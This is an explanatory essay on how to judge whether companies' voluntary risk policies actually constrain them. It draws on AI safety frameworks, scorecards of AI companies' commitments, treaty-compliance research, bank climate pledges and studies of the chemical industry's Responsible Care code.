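# How to tell whether a company's self-imposed risk policy binds

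## What it means for a company's own rule to bind

A self-imposed risk policy is a rule about limiting harm that a company adopts without being legally required to. Chemical manufacturers have such policies for plant safety, banks for lending to polluting industries, and drug companies for their marketing. Developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have written them since 2023. Governments, investors and customers often rely on these policies where no statute exists, so it matters whether a policy changes what the company does. A policy binds when the company acts differently, at some disadvantage to itself, than it would have without the policy.

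In AI, such a rule usually takes the form of a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or halts. Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must act. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with basic scientific training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For models that reach a higher threshold, "Critical", it also promises safeguards during development. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the companies set capability thresholds, nine state conditions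 for halting a release and eight for halting development. Only seven commit to tests that draw out a model's full abilities.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that most AI risk-management measures were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but each developer sets its own thresholds. Those thresholds are therefore still self-imposed, even where breaking them would be unlawful.

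### The release date

Economists call a constraint binding when removing it would change the choice. Suppose a company earns most by releasing its new model on day 100, because an earlier release would be unfinished and a later one would lose customers to rivals. Releasing the model d days before or after day 100 costs the company 0.02d² million dollars. The company's policy forbids release until its safety tests have ended.

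If the tests end on day 90, the policy is slack, because the company releases on day 100 as it would have done anyway. If the tests end on day 130, a company that keeps its policy waits thirty days and gives up 0.02 × 30², or $18 million. That sum measures how hard the policy binds. A related measure, the shadow price, is the most the company would pay to have the tests finish one day sooner. The shadow price is about $1.2 million when the tests end on day 130 and zero when they end on day 90.

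A policy's wording is the same whether or not it binds, so nobody can tell from the text alone. A policy can also go years without constraining the company, then start to bind because a competitor's launch makes the company want to launch earlier.

The preferred date is hard to establish because it has to reflect every pressure on the company except the policy, and no public record shows what the company would have done without the policy. A company with no policy might still test its model because it fears lawsuits or because its engineers insist. If those pressures alone would have held the release until day 120, the policy accounts for only ten of the thirty days. The same comparison applies to burdens other than delay, such as money spent on security or features withheld from customers.

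### Four outcomes

Once a company has a policy, events can go four ways.

| Outcome | In the example | Compliance record | Days of delay due to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept at a cost | Tests end on day 130; release on day 130 | Compliant | 30 |
| Kept without effort | Tests end on day 90; release on day 100 | Compliant | 0 |
| Broken | Tests end on day 130; release on day 100 | Breach | 0 |
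| Rewritten | On day 95 the company drops the requirement to finish testing; release on day 100 | Compliant with the policy then in force | 0 |

Three of these outcomes can pass as compliance, but the policy changed the release date in only one of them. Rewriting the policy is the hardest outcome to judge. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for revision. Anthropic has rewritten its policy more than once, and could have good technical reasons for a change as well as commercial ones.

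A policy can affect what a company does even if the company eventually breaches it. Suppose the company waits until day 115 and then breaks its rule by releasing the model with its tests unfinished. The rule has still delayed the release by fifteen days and cost the company $4.5 million.

### Talk, commitment and practice

Publishing a policy is easy, so a sceptic may ask why anyone should take notice. Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that a speaker can make and go back on without penalty. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject the view that listeners should always ignore such statements. Listeners can learn more when the speaker's interests are closer to their own. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, show this for a speaker who knows a value that the listener does not. In their model, the speaker reports only a range that contains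 the value.

For example, suppose a model's safety is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and only the developer knows the figure. The developer always wants a regulator to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth. The regulator can't trust an exact report, because the developer would inflate it. But the developer can still report honestly whether the figure is below or above 0.3. The regulator then estimates 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose true figure is 0.3 would like the regulator to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates. Developers below 0.3 therefore prefer the low estimate and developers above it prefer the high one, so nobody gains by lying. If the developer wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no report carries any information.

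Promises about future conduct face an additional test. Farrell and Rabin call a promise self-committing if, once others believe it, the speaker has a reason to carry it out. If two friends want to eat together and one tells the other which restaurant she is going to, she has a reason to go there once her friend believes her. The promise to wait until day 130 fails this test because on day 100 the company gains $18 million by releasing, whether or not anyone believed the promise.

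In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how a party can make a promise credible by giving up options in advance or attaching a penalty to using them. If the company would forfeit a $25 million deposit by releasing early, it will wait, because waiting costs only $18 million. A $10 million deposit would not be enough. A legal duty to comply, or a reputation the company would lose by breaking its promise, can serve as such a deposit.

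The penalty for breaking a promise has to grow with the size of the promise. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) calculates this for two states that start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Each state is tempted to keep its own tariff high while the other cuts, and only the threat of retaliation holds it back. A 5% cut needs a threat of retaliation lasting two periods. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating.

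A company can also mean what it publishes and still not follow it. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a gap between the policy on paper and what staff do. In a 1977 article on formal structure as "myth and ceremony", John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt structures that outsiders expect, then shield daily work from them by avoiding close inspection. In the release example, managers might record the tests as complete on day 100 when staff had run only a shortened version.

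In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished the gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, in which staff carry out a policy faithfully but it does little for its purpose. A company could run every test until day 130, lose its $18 million, and learn nothing about the danger because the tests were poor. Its policy would bind, but evidence that a policy binds does not show that it makes anyone safer.

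### Why a company would bind itself

A company can profit from adopting a binding policy even if the policy later costs it money, because adopting a policy and keeping it are two separate decisions. Suppose a hospital chain signs a $40 million contract because the developer has promised never to release an untested model. The contract makes adopting the policy profitable. On day 100, the hospitals have already paid, and keeping the policy still costs the developer $18 million.

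Acharya, Engle and Wang, in *Corporate Climate Commitments*, apply a more elaborate version of this argument to pledges to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Firms in their model care only about profit, and each firm's investment in clean technology makes that technology cheaper for the rest. A small firm ignores this effect because it cannot shift total investment, but a large firm can, as can a group of firms with the same institutional owners. If such a firm or group pledges first and invests more than it otherwise would, others adopt the technology too, which lowers its own costs of decarbonising and the carbon tax it later pays. The argument depends on firms expecting to pay a carbon tax, because otherwise a purely profit-driven firm would save nothing by decarbonising.

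Acharya, Engle and Wang examined 3,560 firms in *Strategic Commitments to Decarbonize* and found that 9% had made a net-zero commitment between 2016 and 2023, with larger firms more likely to have made one. That pattern fits the theory, but it could also arise because large firms attract more campaigners and journalists and therefore have more use for a pledge that changes nothing.

Other motives for adopting a rule can be explained without a model. A company may hope to head off regulation, or to protect a reputation it shares with its competitors, as chemical firms did with their Responsible Care code. Investors, customers or employees may demand a policy. Senior managers may want a fixed rule because they expect their staff or successors to cut corners under deadline pressure.

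Rivals may also want to coordinate, since several developers might each be willing to test for longer if the others do the same. Farrell and Rabin discuss a game with this structure, the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone catches nothing. The statement "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, because if the partner believes it, the speaker will want to follow through. But a speaker who plans to catch rabbits would also like the partner to believe it, so the game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the statement is not credible. Farrell and Rabin suspect that talking would still help.

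### Compliance and the missing counterfactual

The obvious way to check whether a policy binds is to count how often the company follows it. Scholars of international law tried this with treaties. By the early 1990s, several had reported that states mostly comply even with little enforcement, and they inferred that enforcement is not very important.

Downs and colleagues replied with a story about school orchestras. A school board member counts the wrong notes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and in a neighbouring district, which has not. She finds equally few in both and decides that rehearsals waste money, overlooking that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years negotiating obligations they expect to break.

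The board member needed a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose "depth", the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By that standard, several well-kept agreements were shallow. The interim arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and its signatories broke it repeatedly. For example, two American aircraft carriers displaced about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. A compliance rate therefore doesn't show how demanding a rule is.

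It is harder to tell whether a company's own rule binds it than whether a treaty binds a state. A state needs other states to agree to a weak treaty, while a company can set its own threshold at a level it does not expect its models to reach.

Measuring a rule's depth requires estimating what would have happened without it. Downs and colleagues suggest using either conduct at the time of signing or a projection of the earlier trend, and they admit that both are crude. Such estimates fail for their own examples, the treaties at the end of the Cold War. These treaties required deep cuts, including a 40% cut in strategic warheads, but the Soviet system was collapsing, so its conduct was a poor guide to what it would have done without them. An AI company's past release schedule is a similarly doubtful baseline because its competitors and technology change from one model to the next.

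### Selection

Companies without a safety policy provide a good baseline for companies with one only if the two groups were alike to begin with. Comparing them can run into a problem called selection, where the companies that adopt a policy were already more careful than the others.

Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than other members to impose restrictions. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) reexamined the same records, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the run-up to signing, so much of the improvement came before the promise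 could bind them.

She then fitted a model in which unmeasured traits, such as a government's attachment to liberal economic policy, can affect both the decision to sign and later conduct. In this model, signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year of liberalisation and had virtually no effect after that. She argues that the treaty mostly screens out countries that would not comply, because qualifying for it takes effort, and that markets can take a signature as a sign that a government was already reliable.

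Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. A government that lifts its restrictions early to prepare for signing is responding to the treaty, so a comparison that starts on the signing date misses part of the effect. When they reran von Stein's model without its correction for selection, the estimate for countries that had restricted payments in the previous year rose only from about 10 points to 14. This suggests that other choices, such as how to model the passage of time, explained much of the gap between the two studies.

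They themselves used matching, pairing each signatory with a country that had behaved almost identically over four years but did not then sign. They could find pairs for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. Among these pairs, they found a reduction of 24.2 points in the year after signing (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1). Matching can only balance measured traits, so a government's private resolve could still account for some of the difference.

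Competent researchers reached estimates ranging from almost nothing to 27 points using three decades of data on more than a hundred countries. A similar comparison of frontier AI companies would be limited to the twelve adopters in METR's list, each of which chose whether to publish a framework and how demanding to make it.

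## Scoring policies and disclosures against a checklist

The easiest evidence to collect about a company's policy is what the company publishes, both the policy and later accounts of what it has done. Researchers can score these documents by breaking a promise into small questions, looking for a public answer to each and adding up the results. They have done this for banks' climate plans, drug companies' transparency policies and, more recently, AI companies' safety promises.

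### From a promise to a score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they made to the Biden administration. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included protecting models from theft, testing them for dangerous abilities and marking AI-generated images.

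The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators and specified what would earn a yes or a no on each. For example, one commitment included both "empowering trust and safety teams" and protecting children, so they scored these separately. Only Google and Inflection earned a yes on the trust and safety indicator, which required a company to name such a team and indicate in its documents that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

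The researchers searched by hand and with an AI search tool for material the companies had released by 31 December 2024, leaving out press reports and leaks. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, supporting each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 pairs (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the other 117 before settling on a final score for each.

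Wang and colleagues call the 75.6% agreement substantial, but they did not correct it for chance. Because the final scores were split almost evenly between yes and no, chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, so 75.6% is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments.

Companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. However, a yes on the checklist can mean very little. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they already had a commercial reason to do. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of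 child sexual exploitation.

The scores also don't show how much of what companies did was a result of signing. The AI search covered everything since the start of 2023, so a company could earn credit for work it had done before it signed. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already a better fit for the early signatories' business practices, which would make the gap a selection effect.

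### When silence scores zero

A score of zero in this study means the researchers did not find enough public evidence. The company may have broken its promise, or kept it and published nothing about it.

The problem is worst for the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score here was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. With three indicators for each of 16 companies, that is eight yeses out of 48. The other 40 could be broken promises, promises kept but not disclosed, or a mixture of the two. Even if every published claim is accurate, the true compliance rate could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

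Companies have good reason not to disclose how they guard their weights, since the details could help a thief. They had also promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that the promises were public and high-profile, and that each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. The rule is a fair way to press companies for disclosure, but it makes the total score a poor measure of whether they kept their promises.

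### Scoring the text of safety frameworks

One way around the problem is to score only the text of a policy. A framework that does not mention audits contains no commitment to audits, whatever the company does in private. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies this way in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They drew their 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

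Each criterion has a weight and is scored from 0% to 100%. A brief mention scores 10%, a moderately detailed treatment 50% and an exemplary one 100%. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored three of the four parts of the assessment and another scored the fourth, then two more reviewed all the scores.

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, with 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so a low score does not show that a company is unusually careless. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had also helped to write G42's framework.

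They also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing provision on each of the 65 criteria. To see how this works with two equally weighted criteria, suppose one company scores 75% on audits and 10% on thresholds, while another scores 10% and 50%. Their totals are 42.5% and 30%, but a company that copied the first one's audit provision and the second one's threshold provision would score 62.5%.

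Stelling and colleagues take the 54% as evidence that higher scores are feasible. It shows that some company was willing to write each provision, but each company may have chosen the provisions that were easiest for it to adopt. Promising audits is easy for a firm that already employs auditors, but could be expensive for a rival. Nobody has yet shown that one company could adopt the whole set.

A good score is also weak evidence that a policy is demanding. A company can define its capability thresholds precisely and still set them too high to catch a dangerous model. It can also ignore its own policy. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised in its framework.

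### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, considers both companies' policies and evidence of their conduct. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Its 37 indicators fall into six areas and include test results, reported incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute also sent each company a survey, which five returned.

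Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and could weigh the indicators within each area as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F zero. Anthropic led with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers criticised the four highest-scoring companies for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development.

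Experts can recognise a hollow policy that would pass a yes/no test, but outsiders can't easily check their judgment. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody else can calculate how closely the reviewers agreed. The reviewers disagreed about how to interpret missing evidence. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers.

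Mistral, which came last with 0.33, rejects the approach. The Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes the company's objection that the index penalises open models. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so the businesses that use them can add whatever safety controls they need. The complaint has some merit, because one indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training, which is hard to do once the weights are public. But a company that publishes weights can still publish a safety framework. Mistral promised one at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and the institute found none.

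Other objections concern the graders and the choice of indicators. Axios points out that several panel members are prominent critics of the industry's approach to risk. The institute acknowledges that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises because they are subject to binding rules, and it gave its reviewers a summary of those rules.

### Reading a change in a score

A company's score can change between assessments for reasons other than a change in its conduct. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), xAI scored 1.17. By the following summer its score had dropped to 0.65, and for the first time it had not returned the survey. Returning the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, where xAI fell from a C to a D. The survey also asks at length about whistleblowing, which is part of the governance section, where xAI fell from a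 D to an F. Worse conduct and the missing survey may each explain some of the decline, but readers cannot tell from the grades how much.

The Transition Pathway Initiative, an investor-led group with a research centre at the London School of Economics, scores large banks' climate policies on yes/no questions, using only what the banks publish. *State of transition in the banking sector* (Jahn, Brochard and colleagues, 2024) reported that 38 banks met an average of 15% of 72 criteria. *State of the Banking Transition 2025* (Brochard, Diaz Puerto and colleagues, 2025) reported an average of 18% for 36 banks on 77 criteria. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the number of banks and the number of criteria both changed.

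The researchers had changed both the banks and the questions, so the apparent progress may not be real. They had dropped twelve American banks, including ten regional lenders with very low scores, and added ten others. Among the 26 banks and 67 criteria common to both years, 95% of the scores stayed the same and the average fell by less than one percentage point.

The few changes were more informative than the average. Some banks replaced words such as "commitment" and "target" with "ambition" and "aspiration". Wells Fargo abandoned its net-zero commitment and its targets for individual industries, and removed its climate disclosures. A bank that had removed only the disclosures would have lost many of the same points.

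The choice of benchmark can affect the results even more than the choice of banks. Brochard and colleagues also compared banks' targets for lending to electricity companies with the emission cuts needed to limit warming to below 2°C. Of 28 banks, 27 had targets in line with a global benchmark for those cuts, but only four had targets in line with the benchmark for their home region.

### Turning a sentence into a test

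Scoring a policy's wording is most useful when it identifies promises that an outsider could later catch the company breaking. Such a promise needs an actor, a trigger, an action and a deadline. OpenAI comes close when it promises to hold back models at its "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. But "sufficiently" is vague, so an observer has to supply a measure. For example, an observer could predict that if OpenAI classifies a model as "High" for biological risk, the model will refuse at least 95 of 100 dangerous requests on a fixed list from the day of its public release.

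Google's report to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that collects AI companies' accounts of how they manage risk, contains a sentence that is hard to score against a checklist: "We may use additional external evaluators to test a model for relevant capabilities". Google adds that it would do this if it needed another signal of how close a model is to its capability thresholds.

| Part | OpenAI's promise, as a prediction | Google's sentence |
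|---|---|---|
| Actor | OpenAI | Google |
| Trigger | OpenAI classifies a model as "High" for biological risk | Google decides that it needs another signal |
| Action | Safeguards block at least 95 of 100 listed requests | Google may or may not use more outside evaluators |
| Deadline | Day of public release | None |
| Result that would count as a breach | The model answers six or more requests | None |

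Google could hire ten outside evaluators or none without contradicting its sentence. The OpenAI prediction can fail, but it also has weaknesses. The observer chose the figure of 95, so OpenAI could dispute a failure. OpenAI also classifies its own models, so it controls the trigger. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. An observer should list such exceptions in advance, or OpenAI could invoke one after any failure.

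A fixed date removes some of these difficulties. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a voluntary group of banks, urged its members to extend their climate targets to capital-market business, such as helping clients to sell bonds, by November 2025. Anyone could have checked in December whether they had done so. By mid-July, only 10 of the 36 banks that Brochard and colleagues assessed had targets covering any of this business. The alliance shut down in October, before the deadline.

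Observers can write such predictions as soon as a company makes a promise, before anyone knows which result would be convenient. One opportunity came in November 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the pledge lacks effective enforcement.

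### Scores and conduct

A checklist can show what a policy contains, how much a company discloses and whether its promises are precise enough to test, but it can't show that the policy binds, even when the scorers have perfect information. For example, on an indicator for completing safety tests before release, a developer that delayed a model's release to finish its tests gets the same score as one that finished them before the planned release date.

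Researchers could better judge whether signing a commitment changes what companies do by scoring the same companies before and after they sign, alongside similar companies that never sign. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once. They recommend that companies report on each commitment, for instance after six months, partly to clarify whether it changed their actions. But companies would still write these reports themselves, so a stronger comparison needs records of conduct that don't depend on what a company chooses to say about its policy, such as pollution measurements or data on individual loans.

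## Chemical plants inside and outside the industry's safety code

American chemical plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the federal government since 1987, whether or not their owners follow a voluntary code. Several teams of researchers have used these reports, along with federal accident records, to test Responsible Care, the safety and environmental code of the industry's main trade association, by comparing plants inside and outside it.

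### A code without outside checks

In 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killing thousands of people and damaging the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the major companies realised that none of them could calm the public alone. In October 1989 the members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, ratified a safety code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

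The code had ten principles and more than a hundred management practices, on matters from emergency planning to waste. It set standards for companies' practices but not for their results. For example, members had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but chose the size of the reduction themselves. They could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less office paper.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. By the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the code, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By contrast, the nuclear industry's equivalent body twice passed its own assessment of an operator to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered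 a shutdown.

Leaders of the Chemical Manufacturers Association knew they had a credibility problem. The minutes of their *Executive Committee Meeting* (1992) record a long discussion about how to measure progress credibly when members had agreed only to improve from year to year at their own pace. The discussion covered "discomfort with third party audits" and whether hard data, such as emissions reports, could be used to verify improvement.

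That same year, campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group tested the code's requirement that members make their safety and environmental policies public. They telephoned 192 plants with nine questions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that 58% responded and that 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. The association introduced peer review in 1996 but did not require outside certification until 2005.

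### An emissions register that covers everyone

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes plants' reports as the Toxics Release Inventory. A plant with at least ten full-time employees must report if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds. The inventory suits a study of Responsible Care because it covers both members and non-members, and its data begin before the code was adopted.

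King and Lenox weighted each chemical by the size of spill that a company must report as an emergency, because adding up pounds of emissions would treat every chemical as equally dangerous. The threshold is one pound for a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They used only the 246 chemicals that stayed on the list throughout, because otherwise chemicals added to the list would have looked like an increase in pollution.

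Plants estimate their own emissions for the inventory, so the data are independent of the code but not of the companies. The inventory also omits how much each plant produces, so researchers have to use the number of employees as a rough substitute. A plant that replaces workers with machines can therefore seem to pollute more for its size. The quantity released also does not show the level of risk to health, according to the EPA's *Chemical Manufacturing* page.

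King and Lenox first used the data to see who had joined. Members in 1990 were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than other companies in the same branches of the industry. Von Stein had argued that the more reliable governments signed the IMF treaty, whereas Responsible Care attracted the dirtier companies, perhaps because they had more to gain from its advice or reputation. Anyone who simply compared members' pollution with non-members' would therefore blame the code for differences that existed when it began.

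### Comparing changes instead of levels

The method called difference-in-differences gets around this problem by comparing changes. Researchers calculate the change among members and subtract the change among non-members over the same period. The non-members' change stands in for what members would have done without the code. As an equation:

emissions of plant i in year t = aᵢ + bₜ + δ × (member × after) + eᵢₜ

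Here aᵢ is the plant's usual level, bₜ captures anything that affects all plants in a given year, and eᵢₜ is what remains unexplained. The term "member × after" equals 1 for members' plants once the code exists and 0 otherwise, so δ is the estimated effect of the code.

Suppose members' plants emit an average of 100 tonnes before the code and 70 after it, while non-members' plants go from 60 tonnes to 36. Members cut 30 tonnes and non-members 24, so δ is −6 and the code seems to have removed six tonnes per plant. But members cut 30% and non-members 40%, so in percentage terms the code appears to have made members' cuts smaller. The method assumes that both groups would have changed in parallel without the code, and the answer can depend on whether "parallel" means equal changes in tonnes or in percentages.

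King and Lenox used data on 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They calculated the percentage by which each company cut its toxicity-weighted emissions from one year to the next, then adjusted for the company's size and other traits. The table gives the results in percentage points a year, relative to the rate at which non-members were cutting emissions before 1990.

| | 1987–1989 | 1990–1996 | Change |
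|---|---|---|---|
| Members | −1.9 | −0.2 | +1.7 |
| Non-members | 0 | +10.8 | +10.8 |
| Difference | −1.9 | −11.0 | −9.1 |

Non-members began to improve much faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about the same pace as before. The 95% confidence interval for the final figure is about −17 to −2.

King and Lenox also measured each company's improvement relative to others in its branch, using only the years from 1990. Members again improved more slowly. They then gave each company its own baseline, known as a fixed effect, to remove any lasting difference between companies. The estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant, and it now depended on the few companies that joined or left the association after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the code had slowed members' improvement, and more confident that it had not made them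 improve faster than non-members.

The code could have worked even if members cut emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that it may have drawn outside attention to companies that had not joined. If those companies cleaned up in response, comparing the two groups would count a benefit of the code against it. But members' own pace barely changed, so the code could have made them cut emissions only if they would otherwise have slowed down while the rest of the industry sped up.

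### Finding a push into the code

Difference-in-differences removes the effect of lasting differences between members and non-members, but it can't remove the effect of a change that coincides with joining. For example, a company might join because it is about to open a dirtier production line and wants protection from criticism.

Researchers can try to solve this with an instrumental variable, something that pushes certain companies into the code but has no other connection with their pollution. They work with two equations:

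membership = c × instrument + other influences

pollution = δ × membership + other influences

Some of the "other influences" appear in both equations, which makes the code's own effect hard to isolate. For example, an ambitious new manager might both join the code and cut pollution. A valid instrument is a push toward membership that is unrelated to the other influences on pollution. In the simplest case, researchers estimate the code's effect by dividing the difference in pollution between plants with and without the push by the difference in their membership rates.

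Suppose 60% of plants with the push belong to members, compared with 40% of plants without it. Plants with the push emit 98 tonnes on average and the others emit 100. The push changed membership for only one plant in five, so those plants must account for the whole difference, and the estimated effect of membership is −2 ÷ 0.2, or −10 tonnes. Now suppose that whatever created the push also directly cut emissions by one tonne per plant. Membership then explains only one of the two tonnes, so its true effect is −1 ÷ 0.2, or −5 tonnes, and ignoring the one-tonne direct cut made the estimate wrong by five tonnes.

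In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked at a company's other plants for pressure that could push it to join the code. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow can join at little extra cost. Its membership then covers all its plants, including one in Louisiana that faces no such pressure. Their instruments included the share of emissions at a company's other plants that came under strict federal technology standards, and the characteristics of the neighbourhoods around those plants.

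This reasoning fails if Dow's engineers apply what they learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, as a well-run company might want them to. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested whether their instruments gave consistent estimates and found no sign of a conflict, but instruments that share a flaw can also give consistent estimates.

Companies with a single plant have no other plants to provide an instrument, so for the full sample Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used whether a company had belonged to the association before the code, how common membership was in its branch of the industry, and whether it had been a member the year before. Membership the year before raises an average plant's probability of membership from under 2% to 91%. But a company's reasons for being a member last year probably still apply this year, so this instrument may bring back the selection problem it was meant to remove.

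The working paper covers 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001. Its main outcome is toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. Before the researchers corrected for selection, members' plants polluted about a quarter more than similar plants outside the code. After the correction, the gap was about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Some models that split the data by period showed increases of 7 to 9%, but these were significant only at a looser standard.

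The version published in 2013 reports a larger effect. Using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies, it found that membership raised pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting pollution by about 4% a year. Relative to plant size, the increase was 15.1%. The two versions differ on whether the code made pollution worse, but neither found that it reduced pollution.

Joining might increase pollution if membership protects a company from pressure to clean up. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members' plants received fewer planned government inspections than non-members' plants, and possibly more lenient ones. These were workplace safety inspections, so they can't directly explain the pollution results, but the finding does show that a company could benefit from joining without cutting its emissions.

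### Fewer accidents, at least on paper

The same two economists reached a more favourable conclusion about safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants belonging to 1,867 companies, again from 1988 to 2001, and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, which employers must report to the federal workplace safety regulator. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the code, the estimate was 0.66.

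For the larger estimate, the two economists used the share of a company's toxic emissions that counted as hazardous air pollutants as their instrument. Federal law already required companies to control these pollutants, so a company that emitted a lot of them would find the code's pollution rules cheap to follow. The instrument must also have no direct effect on accidents. They argue that equipment for burning or absorbing fumes does little to prevent falls or explosions, and that toxic emissions usually take years to make people ill. But a company might replace other ageing equipment when it installs the controls, and that could make its plants safer whether or not it joined the code.

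The instrument's effect on membership is also uncertain. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, companies with a higher share of hazardous pollutants were more likely to join. *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2017) reports the opposite in a similar model. The periods and samples differ, so neither result refutes the other, but the reversal casts doubt on the explanation of why the instrument works.

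Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give the accident rates behind the estimates in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on the study. The table shows the rates for members' plants, in accidents per 100 plants a year.

| | Actual rate | Model's estimate with the code | Model's estimate without the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 1.59 | 1.32 | 4.31 |
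| Accidents involving process safety or breaches related to the code | 1.19 | 0.95 | 6.70 |

Non-members' plants had 1.12 serious accidents per 100 plants a year. If the model is right, members' plants would have had almost four times that rate without the code. Nobody observed this higher rate, but it is possible, since more dangerous companies may have been more eager to join.

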